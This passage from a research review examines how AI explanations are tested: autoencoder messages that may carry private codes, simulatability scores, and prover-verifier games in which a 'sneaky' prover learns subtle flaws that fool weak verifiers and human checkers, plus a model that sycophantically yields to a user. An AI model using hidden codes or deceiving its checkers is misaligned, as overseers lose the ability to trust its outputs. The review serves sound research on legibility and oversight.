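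The median also doesn't reflect some bad cases. About 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, even though a judge considered their meaning unchanged. Denamganaï notes that nobody could identify these paraphrases by reading them.

Paraphrasing can't detect codes that swap one ordinary meaning for another. If an explaining model and its decoder use "Ohio" for Texas, a good paraphraser will keep "Ohio", and the decoder will still read it as Texas. Paraphrasing also can't detect the code used by the autoencoder trained from false statements, which Zhang and Turner describe in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), because a careful paraphrase of a false statement is still false. Paraphrasing every message during training would discourage codes in punctuation or unusual synonyms, but it would do little to prevent codes that swap meanings.

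### Compare with shuffled messages

All the tests so far measure what a decoder does. Denamganaï instead asked whether an outside reader could use an explanation to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones. He ran Qwen2.5-7B on the text of 96 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and recorded its activations. Another copy of Qwen wrote short accounts of each conversation's topic, the type of exchange, and what the user and the assistant did. It then changed one or two claims in each account to create up to eight false versions. For example, it changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

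The reader is given the NLA's explanation of a single activation near the end of the conversation, but not the conversation itself. The reader's score is the average share of rival accounts it ranks below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model, scored 0.615 as the reader, so the explanations seem to have helped.

But most of that advantage had nothing to do with them. When Denamganaï gave the same reader an explanation from a different conversation, it still scored 0.563. Presumably the edits had left traces that made the rivals look less natural. The useful quantity is how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right explanation closes:

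gain = (score with the right message − score with a shuffled message) ÷ (1 − score with a shuffled message)

Here the gain is 12% (0.052 ÷ 0.437). The correction can change which reader looks best. When the true accounts were reworded, one decoder scored 0.721, but it scored 0.699 with the wrong explanations.

A shuffled message may be worse than no message, because it may steer the reader towards a false account. In that case the gain exaggerates how much the right message helps. A third condition with no message would show whether this is happening.

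The shuffling also has to be thorough. Dingeto at first tested probes on the next activation in the list, and they did better than chance because neighbouring activations often came from the same document and contained the same facts. Moving halfway down the list fixed the problem.

### Ask a reader to reject close alternatives

Denamganaï compared this task with an easier one in which the false accounts described other conversations. The table shows the gains for Qwen. He used a decoder as a reader by converting the explanation and each account into activations, then ranking the accounts by how closely their activations matched the explanation's.

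| Reader and evidence | Finds the right conversation | Finds the true account among close rivals | Same, with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language model reading the explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Trained decoder reading the explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's decoder reading the explanation | 64% | 18% | 7% |
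| Linear probe reading the activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

Readers could identify the conversation from the explanations, with gains of 58% to 74%, but could rarely use them to reject a close rival. The decoders and the probe did no better than the language model, and their gains in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. They had probably been responding to the wording of the true account. With Gemma-3-12B, a language model reading the explanations gained about 25%, which is better but far below the gain possible with the transcript.

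A more capable reader probably wouldn't have helped much against the close rivals. When Denamganaï replaced DeepSeek with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the gain on finding the right conversation fell from 73% to 52%, but the gain against close rivals only fell from 12% to 11%. The reader's ability matters when the text contains something to work out, and there seems to have been little in the text that either model could use against the close rivals.

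Some of the detail may never have reached the verbalizer. A probe that perfectly recovered a standard numerical summary of the conversation would have gained 81% against close rivals, but the real probe, which had to predict that summary from one activation, gained only 17%. Giving the verbalizer several activations, as Bazzani and Mossing did, might therefore help more than finding a better reader. The training objective also contributes because it never requires the verbalizer and decoder to rule out a false account, so a general summary that suits the decoder can earn a high reward.

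These figures may understate what auditors can learn, for two reasons. Denamganaï used one explanation per conversation, while an auditor can read explanations at many tokens and look for claims that recur. The test also favored the transcript, because it included a rival only if a judge who had read the transcript rejected it.

The more basic problem is that nobody needs an NLA to learn what is in a transcript. Denamganaï therefore ran a second experiment on something readers can't determine from the transcript. The models answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint changed some answers, and in other cases it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, but running the model without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

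A probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish cases where the hint changed the answer from cases where it didn't. It ranked a changed case above an unchanged one 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% of the time for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. Yet none of the explanations at that token mentioned a hint, and no reader of them gained more than 8%. At the end of the hint, the explanations for Qwen did mention it, whether or not it affected the answer. An auditor reading them would therefore learn only that there was a hint, which is already in the prompt.

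### Telling a code from an uninformative message

A private code could have caused the poor results with close rivals. To check, Denamganaï compared each autoencoder's own decoder with the decoder from the other model. For Qwen's explanations, the other model's decoder had a gain 0.3 percentage points higher than Qwen's own, with an uncertainty of about 7 points either way. A code with a small effect therefore remains possible, but it couldn't account for the gap between 12% and nearly 100%.

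Gemma's own decoder gained 12 points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's decoder did, which is evidence of some private convention. The difference reversed when the true accounts were reworded, and Denamganaï has no explanation for that. Even Gemma's own decoder, which has learned whatever convention there is, gained less than 30%.

So the released autoencoders mostly have a different problem from the ones in the artificial worlds. There, the messages contained information that only the trained decoder could read. The released autoencoders write English that outsiders can read, but much of the detail is missing or invented. The tests should give different results for these two failures:

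| Test | Private code | Uninformative English |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one claim | The decoder depends on false claims | The decoder depends on few specific claims |
| Replace the decoder | Dependence on false claims collapses | Little changes |
| Paraphrase | The score falls if the code depends on exact wording | Little changes |
| Offer close alternatives | Readers do badly and may prefer a false account | Readers do about as well as with a shuffled message |

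A message could fail in both ways at once, and Gemma's may do so to some extent. The last test in the table is the only one that detects both failures, but it can't distinguish them without a decoder swap. A designer who runs only the swap and the paraphrase could approve readable messages from which people learn almost nothing.

The two problems also have different remedies. Adding an outside reader to the reward would discourage a code, but it would help with uninformative English only if the reader's task required the missing details. Denamganaï proposes adding true and false accounts to the training objective, so that the speaker gets a higher reward for text that distinguishes between them.

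Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reconstruction task instead, rewarding explanations for distinguishing between whole distributions of possible activations, including those with the same average. In their experiments with Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, standard training made explanations more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details and bad writing. The new reward kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of both problems. They could see this because they scored usefulness, support and writing quality separately.

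### Test people

Neither Dingeto nor Denamganaï tested people. Denamganaï used language models instead because people couldn't have made so many comparisons. We don't know how well these models stand in for an auditor.

A simple version of the experiment would show each participant two accounts, a true one and a close rival, and ask which is true. Some participants would also get the right explanation, some would get one from another conversation, and some would get none. In a second task, participants would look for planted errors. The participants should have the same expertise as the intended readers. They also shouldn't see practice examples with answers unless the real readers will get them, since the examples could teach them a code.

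Such a study might have to be large. Suppose people choose correctly 61.5% of the time with the right explanation and 56.3% of the time with the wrong one, as the language model did when reading about Qwen. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,400 independent choices in each condition, and more if each person made several. If the explanations were nearly as informative as the transcript, a few dozen choices would be enough. It therefore makes sense to run the automatic tests first and save the human study for messages that pass them.

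## Scoring explanations with a model that predicts behaviour

People often read an explanation to learn what a model will do next, for instance whether it would give the same answer to a reworded question. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps a simulator make such predictions. Unlike a decoder, a simulator can be a person, so researchers can give people and models the same test.

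### The gain from an explanation

The basic score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Accuracy here means agreement with the explained model, even when that model is wrong. The subtraction is the same as in V-information, but measured in correct predictions instead of bits.

An explanation can get a high score by simply repeating the model's answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. To detect it, they show the simulator the explanation without the question. If the simulator can still predict the model's answer, the explanation leaks. They then calculate the gain separately for each group and take the average:

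LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose two explaining models each write 100 explanations, and a simulator that sees only the questions predicts 70 of the 100 answers. These numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 90 | 40 |
| Correct predictions, without → with | 63 → 81 (+20 points) | 28 → 34 (+15 points) |
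| Non-leaking explanations | 10 | 60 |
| Correct predictions, without → with | 7 → 5 (−20 points) | 42 → 48 (+10 points) |
| Basic gain | +16 points | +12 points |
| LAS | 0 | +12.5 points |

Model A has the higher basic score because it usually gives the answer away, but its other explanations mislead the simulator. Model B's explanations help in both groups, so it has the higher LAS. However, the adjustment makes the score sensitive to individual predictions. Half of A's LAS depends on ten explanations, so changing one of those predictions would move it by 5 points.

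This is a practical problem because most explanations leak. Hase and colleagues used explanations that people had written for two datasets. About 85% leaked on a dataset of common-sense questions, and 97% leaked on one that asks whether one sentence follows from another. A good explanation can leak, since a good reason often implies its conclusion. But when 97% leak, the other 3% count for half the score.

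Whether an explanation leaks also depends on the listener. Three of the researchers played the simulator for 600 examples and could work out the answer from the explanation alone in 428 of them. Their model simulator, a version of T5, did so in 386. A stronger simulator can infer an answer from a subtler hint, so more explanations would probably count as leaking.

### Predicting the answers to other questions

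A simulator can instead predict answers to new questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Someone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, yet it gave the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 answers related questions.

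Chen and colleagues call this kind of test counterfactual simulatability, and they measure two things:

precision = correct predictions ÷ new questions whose answers the explanation implies

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose there are ten new questions, the explanation implies an answer to six, and the model gives the implied answer to four of those six. The precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. If the six questions have an average similarity of 0.3, the generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. A designer needs both measures, because an explanation could have perfect precision on a narrow set of questions.

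On yes-or-no questions that needed several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to help them predict what the model will do.

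Precision doesn't show how well the simulator would have done without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, add that comparison by having the simulator predict each new answer before and after reading the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-stage test with both people and language models.

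Summaries and other long outputs need a looser standard, since no explanation could reveal their exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that a news summary should include the key event. A reader could then expect a summary of a report on the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony, which narrows down the possible summaries.

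*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) goes further in preventing leakage by never showing the simulator an explanation of the question it has to predict. The simulator sees ten similar questions, each with an explanation and the model's probability of answering yes, and then a new question without either. It has to generalise from the ten, somewhat like a student, although its aim is to imitate the model rather than master a subject.

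The questions also have no objectively right answer. If they were about calculus, a simulator able to do calculus could predict any competent model's answers without any information about that model.

Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation, including models' own reasons and lists of influential words. None reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. To check whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation, they had it predict an artificial model whose rule they knew. A rough description of the rule cut the prediction error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Since GPT-4 could use helpful information, the ordinary explanations probably contained little of it. A designer can run the same check on any simulator before trusting a score near zero.

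### Simulators that don't need the explanation

If a simulator can predict the answers by doing the task itself, the explanation may add little. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text classifiers, such as ones that sort biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The simulator usually saw 20 texts with the classifier's labels and some form of explanation, then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The classifier mislabelled half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%.

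With only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. To score that high, they had to make at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier, presumably because the same texts confuse both. For three of the four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4), the most helpful kind of explanation generally added only one to three points.

The problem appeared with the film reviews, where the simulators usually gave the true sentiment and so agreed with the classifier only about half the time. When the researchers told a simulator to copy the classifier even where the two disagreed, the simulator's scores generally fell.

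Very different explanations could also get the same score. One method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", a dental degree, while another linked it to the absence of words such as "Professor" and "Scholarship". On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the simulator averaged 71.2% with either method.

These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little of use. But the clearest gains came on a dataset with classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators' own guesses were worse there, so explanations had more room to help.

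Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" keeps the simulator from answering from its own knowledge, but Poché and colleagues found that it creates a new shortcut. They wrote trivial explanations that only named the real class, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". These explanations reveal nothing about how the classifier decides, yet they scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best real method. When the class names were visible, the trivial explanations made almost no difference.

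A speaker trained on this score would learn to reveal the hidden labels. Banning the class names from explanations wouldn't prevent that, because a synonym would reveal them too. The researchers recommend including the trivial explanations as a baseline in any test with hidden names.

The pattern reversed for the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B. All five combinations of explanations and examples lowered its score, four of them by a statistically significant amount. Poché and colleagues suggest that it may have been less capable, since it also agreed less with the classifiers. However, it is nearly the same size as Qwen-3.5-9B, so parameter count can't be the whole reason. One model is also weak evidence for a general rule. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned in writing, and much stronger ones might behave differently.

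Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and favouring the better ones. A better simulator is less likely to be confused by an explanation but more likely not to need it, so this advice works best with tasks that the simulator can't solve without the explanation.

### Too strong and too weak

Let b be the simulator's accuracy without an explanation. Let c be the chance that the explanation corrects a wrong prediction, and m the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

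gain = (1 − b) × c − b × m

In an invented example, a good explanation corrects 80% of the wrong predictions made by a simulator that can understand it, and a poor one corrects 40%, without either making any right predictions wrong. A weak simulator can't use either explanation, so both change its predictions at random, correcting 10% of the wrong ones and making 10% of the right ones wrong.

| Simulator | Accuracy without an explanation | Gain from the good explanation | Gain from the poor explanation |
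|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | +4 points | +2 points |
| Middling | 60% | +32 points | +16 points |
| Weak | 55% | −1 point | −1 point |

The strong simulator can gain at most 5 points from any explanation, so good and poor explanations score nearly the same. The weak simulator's scores don't distinguish them at all, and only the middling simulator's scores show the difference clearly.

Training has the same problem. On 95% of the questions, the speaker gets full reward for any explanation that doesn't make the strong simulator's prediction worse, so the reward doesn't favour good explanations. Subtracting the accuracy the simulator reaches without an explanation doesn't help, because if a speaker writes ten explanations of the same answer, the subtraction lowers all ten rewards equally and leaves their order unchanged.

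A designer can make a strong simulator more useful by choosing questions it gets wrong. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) kept only the model-written questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the explained model's. But each simulator then needs its own questions, which makes scores from different simulators hard to compare.

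The same explanation can even help a weak simulator and harm a strong one. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for the causes of a model's odd behaviour by editing prompts and rerunning the model. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The simulator has to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

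The researchers then trained models to write explanations like the agent's. On new cases, these helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

If an explanation's predictions are right 75% of the time and every simulator follows them, a simulator that would have been right 55% of the time without the explanation gains 20 percentage points, while one that would have been right 85% of the time loses 10. Scoring with a weak simulator can therefore reward confident guessing that would mislead an expert. If the intended reader is an expert, the simulator's unaided accuracy should be about the same as the expert's.

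This seems to conflict with the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which was the weakest of its group but did worse with explanations. The models may be weak in different ways. The weak simulators of Karvonen and colleagues could evidently use a plain statement about what an edit would do, while Llama may have struggled to apply lists of related words to new texts.

Explanations sometimes score badly because they omit what the simulator needs to know, rather than because the simulator is strong. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 descriptions from natural language autoencoders while it predicted the effects of edits. It did no better than with the transcript alone, and results were similar for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had a description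 that explicitly linked the two as cause and effect, so the predictor had to guess at the link.

### How well models stand in for people

Chen and colleagues found that the stronger of two models was a much better substitute for human simulators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Simulators compared | Yes-or-no questions | Choosing the better of two replies |
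|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 with people | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 with people | 0.34 | 0.06 |

These simulators had to decide what the explanation implied, and to mark a question as unpredictable if the explanation implied nothing about it. That instruction probably discouraged them from solving the task directly. GPT-4's good result is therefore evidence that it interprets explanations much as people do, though it may benefit less from them.

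The human test of ALMANACS suggests that scoring explanations with a model can sometimes miss ones that help people. Ten people each spent 40 hours predicting a model's answers from the same material that GPT-4 had seen. Overall, no kind of explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. But on questions about hiring, the model's own reasons and the lists of influential words helped people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues conclude that their automatic test is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to rate a useless one as useful.

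The same explanation can also help people and models to different degrees. In the 600 examples that Hase and colleagues judged themselves, the gains for people and for T5 correlated at only 0.29. Some explanations misled T5 but not the researchers, and others gave T5 an answer that the researchers had already guessed from the question. T5 had also trained on the explained model's outputs, while the researchers had no practice.

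Switching to a different simulator model can change the conclusion about a set of explanations. Hase and colleagues used T5-Base and then RoBERTa-Large to score the human explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. The LAS fell from 4.3 to −1.1, more than the margins of error would explain. The two models differ in design and pretraining as well as size, so the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

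### Training models to be easier to predict

Hase and colleagues also trained a speaker and a T5 simulator together. In one version, the speaker's reward was

α × p(answer | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation alone)

where p is the simulator's probability for the speaker's answer and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalizes leakage.

A related training method reduced leakage from 86% to 75% for one model, but it improved LAS by a statistically significant amount in only one of four comparisons, from −15.8 to −10.1. That improvement may have been due to chance, because the original model scored −5.6 and −4.7 when the researchers retrained it twice from different random starting points, without the simulator's reward.

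Hase and Potts got much larger gains with a fixed simulator. They used multiple-choice questions with hints, as Denamganaï did, and recorded the model's reasoning. The simulator used that reasoning to predict what the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. They then trained the model to produce the successful versions and avoid the failed ones.

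On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of influential hints, up from 12%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model hadn't just learned to report every hint as influential. In the main result, a combined measure of detection and false alarms rose by about 35 points.

The training changed the wording. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model wrote clipped notes that mentioned her opinion in passing and concluded that eating the donut was minor. After training, it wrote in full sentences that people would typically judge this unacceptable and that it would answer yes. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and answered no. The model still gave in to the user, but readers could now see this in its explanation.

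More predictable reasoning didn't have to be longer. The average length went from 137 words to 133 when the model learned from its rewritten reasoning, but rose to 187 when it learned by reinforcement learning alone with the same measure of success. Hase and Potts suggest that longer reasoning already tended to be more faithful, so reinforcement learning favoured length. Training on rewritten reasoning also worked better on new kinds of hint, with a combined score of 81% compared with 67% for reinforcement learning alone. The training method can therefore affect the wording even when the simulator's standard stays the same.

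The gains were narrow in other ways. For hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. When the researchers replaced the hints with varied follow-up questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four follow-up datasets, a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved, so the improvement there came from changes in the model's answers.

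A model can become easier to predict by changing its behaviour instead of its explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that says it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If that were true, the explanation would make its refusals perfectly predictable, but the rule would be a bad one. A designer should therefore track how well the model does its task, along with the accuracy of a simulator that sees only its answers.

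*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward that doesn't require a simulator to interpret the explanation. The researchers change a factor in the prompt and reward the model for mentioning that factor only if the change altered the model's decision. This avoids rewarding wording that happens to suit one simulator, but it covers only the factors that someone thought to change.

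No published experiment appears to have trained the same speaker with simulators that differ only in strength, so the effect of simulator strength on the speaker's wording is still unknown. The simulator in the hint experiments also has an easy task, because it needs only one plain sentence on whether the hint decided the answer. The rest of the reasoning could remain vague or false without affecting the prediction, so the reward does little to improve it.

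## Training solutions to be checked by a weaker verifier

A verifier that can't solve a problem itself needs steps it can follow, so it may place stricter requirements on a speaker than a simulator does. Prover-verifier games train a speaker, called the prover, against a verifier that is usually much weaker. They are the most direct test so far of whether a weak listener forces a speaker to write clearly.

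### A prover that always argues for yes

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for yes-or-no problems. The two players have different losses:

verifier's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to the true answer)

prover's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

Both players benefit from good evidence when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can only gain by misleading the verifier. The researchers wanted a verifier that was both complete and sound, two terms from the mathematical theory of proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

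In one experiment, each image was a 10-by-10 grid containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was a particular colour, but could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus when the answer was yes. When the answer was no, it sent the coordinates of the most misleading patch, and the verifier rejected the claim after looking there.

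Anil and colleagues trained a second verifier with a prover that always argued for the truth. They then froze both verifiers and optimised new messages to make them accept false claims. The first verifier accepted almost none of these claims. The second accepted all of them, because training with a truthful prover had not required it to learn to check.

The order in which the players choose their strategies also matters. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt, and the prover's best strategy is to send nothing informative. If the verifier commits first to a rule such as "look at the coordinates and accept only if the plus is there", the prover's best response is to send the right coordinates whenever it can. The researchers compared eight orderings of the verifier's choice, the prover's choice and the arrival of the problem. Every equilibrium gave a complete and sound verifier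 only when the verifier chose before seeing the problem or the prover's choice.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to language models solving grade-school maths problems. Because these problems have many possible answers, the prover has two roles instead of always arguing for "yes". A prompt tells it to be either helpful, and solve the problem properly, or sneaky, and include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Both roles share one set of weights. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

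Training proceeds in rounds, and the verifier goes first in each. It reads a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, gives each a score V, and learns to reduce

loss = −log σ(V(correct solution) − V(incorrect solution))

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. A small extra term keeps the scores centred near zero. "Correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one, so a solution with faulty steps and a lucky answer still counts as correct.

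The researchers then freeze the verifier and use reinforcement learning to train the prover on a separate set of problems. In theory, the prover's reward has to meet two conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role (a right answer when helpful, a wrong one when sneaky) must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit the role, those the verifier scores higher must get a higher reward.

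For the next round, both models return to their original weights, and only the collected solutions carry over. The new verifier trains on a mix of solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. Incorrect solutions that fooled the last verifier therefore become labelled examples for the next one, so the sneaky prover has to find a different way to fool it.

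A reward that met both conditions worked poorly in practice. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. They got better results with a reward that breaks the first condition. Let d be a solution's verifier score minus the average score for its batch. Then

reward = d, if d is positive and the solution fits its role

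reward = −d, if d is positive and the solution doesn't fit its role

reward = −1, if d is zero or negative

A helpful prover gets −1 for a correct but slightly unconvincing solution, but only −0.2 for a wrong solution with d = 0.2. This reward therefore favors persuading the verifier over being right, which may be one reason the resulting prover was less accurate. With this reward, a small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance throughout the last round. A designer can use the same check to see whether a verifier is likely to be learning style.

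### Removing the sneaky role

If training doesn't include a sneaky role for the prover, a weak verifier may reward any answer that fools it. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version in which the prover had no role and its reward was the verifier's score. They trained the prover in each round until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, which shows that answers can score highly even when most of them are wrong.

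They added those solutions to the next verifier's training data, and later verifiers usually took longer to fool in the same way. But later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool in other ways, and people judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier rounds. This version also removed the true answer from the prover's reward, so the sneaky role isn't the only difference. The plus-sign experiment is a cleaner comparison because only the prover's incentive changed.

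Recent models can resist some deception without this training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its case over up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. When the researchers told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the acceptance rate rose to 9.1%. But Sonnet was following a prompt, whereas a sneaky prover has thousands of training steps to find the verifier's weaknesses. The runs also included only wrong answers, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

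The sneaky role can help train a critic as well as a prover. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" rewrites one correct step of a solution as an incorrect one, and a critic learns to find it. The generator earns a reward when its error is real and the critic misses it. The critic thus practices locating the faulty step, which a label on the final answer doesn't identify.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

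Kirchner and colleagues prove that a prover and verifier are complete and sound exactly when they are at an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits first. They are complete if the helpful prover always answers correctly and the verifier always accepts its solutions, and sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write.

The theorem assumes that a prover can carry out any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, but real language models can carry out only some rules, and they choose their words partly at random. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, so it shows only what follows if a weak verifier can check a strong prover, not that it can. There is also no guarantee that alternating rounds of training will reach the equilibrium.

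Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a further weakness in the original version of the game. When they relaxed the restrictions that Anil and colleagues placed on the players' strategies, an equilibrium was no longer necessarily a valid proof system, nor the reverse. Hammond and Adam-Day recommend letting the verifier ask questions. When GPT-4o-mini checked programs for subtle bugs with GPT-4o as the prover, every format they tried did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and the formats with questions gained the most, about 11%.

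The theorem doesn't require the solution to be readable. If a verifier can solve every problem itself, it can be complete and sound while ignoring everything except the final answer. Training then doesn't reward the prover for showing its work. It can push the prover towards clear steps only where the verifier can't solve the problem alone, so the verifier's size should matter a great deal.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

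Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover for correctness alone, without a verifier. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then had 75 contractors judge solutions from this prover, from the starting model and from the helpful prover after successive rounds. Each contractor had 45 seconds per solution, without scratch paper or a calculator, and saw balanced numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. The increase in errors was largest on problems that the model often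 got wrong, where readers most need to check the solution.

People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved far more problems. Training against the weak verifier therefore kept the solutions as legible as they were at the start, but no more legible. The starting model had learned partly from mathematics written by people, so its style was already readable.

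This is still useful evidence of transfer from a small verifier to people, because training didn't reward the prover for pleasing human readers. It also comes close to the test proposed earlier for telling clear messages from degraded ones, since the contractors had to spot real errors in solutions that were still difficult. But the short time limit also penalised length, so the contractors may have struggled with the correctness-only solutions partly because they couldn't finish reading them.

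The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, which suggests that solutions that fool a small verifier also fool people. But this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice or fatigue could have affected their scores, as the researchers acknowledge.

The solutions themselves do support the idea that the flaws became subtler. OpenAI gives several attempts at one problem, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from round 1 sets the problem up correctly but claims that 5 × 9 is 36. Anyone who knows their times tables can catch that without reading the problem. In round 3, the sneaky prover multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, so Shawna is 15 and her father is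 75. The arithmetic is right, so the reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The researchers repeated the training with verifiers of other sizes, which they measured by pretraining compute.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result of training | Evidence on legibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and a weak prover | Poor, judging by sample solutions |
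| 1/1,000 | The helpful prover improved and the verifier became harder to fool | Good, in the 45-second test |
| Up to about 1/60 | Much the same course of training as at 1/1,000 | No human test reported |
| Equal | An accurate prover, but the verifier didn't become harder to fool | Poor, judging by sample solutions and the flawed pilot |

When the prover is trained with the smallest verifier, its solution to the problem about Shawna's father begins with sentence after sentence about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations". It then switches from ages to money and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier this weak evidently can't tell mathematics from phrases that sound mathematical. The rival view predicts this kind of degraded message, which is worse than a simplified explanation.

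The result at equal size fits the other hypothesis, that a model explaining to a strong listener can write text people can't read. Kirchner and colleagues instead propose that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, so the verifier never becomes robust. Both explanations could be true, since a verifier as capable as the prover would have little need for the steps.

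Within the workable range, a larger verifier was safer, so the smallest verifier that can be trained is a poor default. The researchers attacked the finished verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three kept succeeding until round 4 against the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

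Hammond and Adam-Day found a similar middle range in a task that didn't involve English. Their verifiers had to decide whether two networks of points and links had the same structure, and they varied the verifiers' width and number of layers. A trained prover helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to question the prover.

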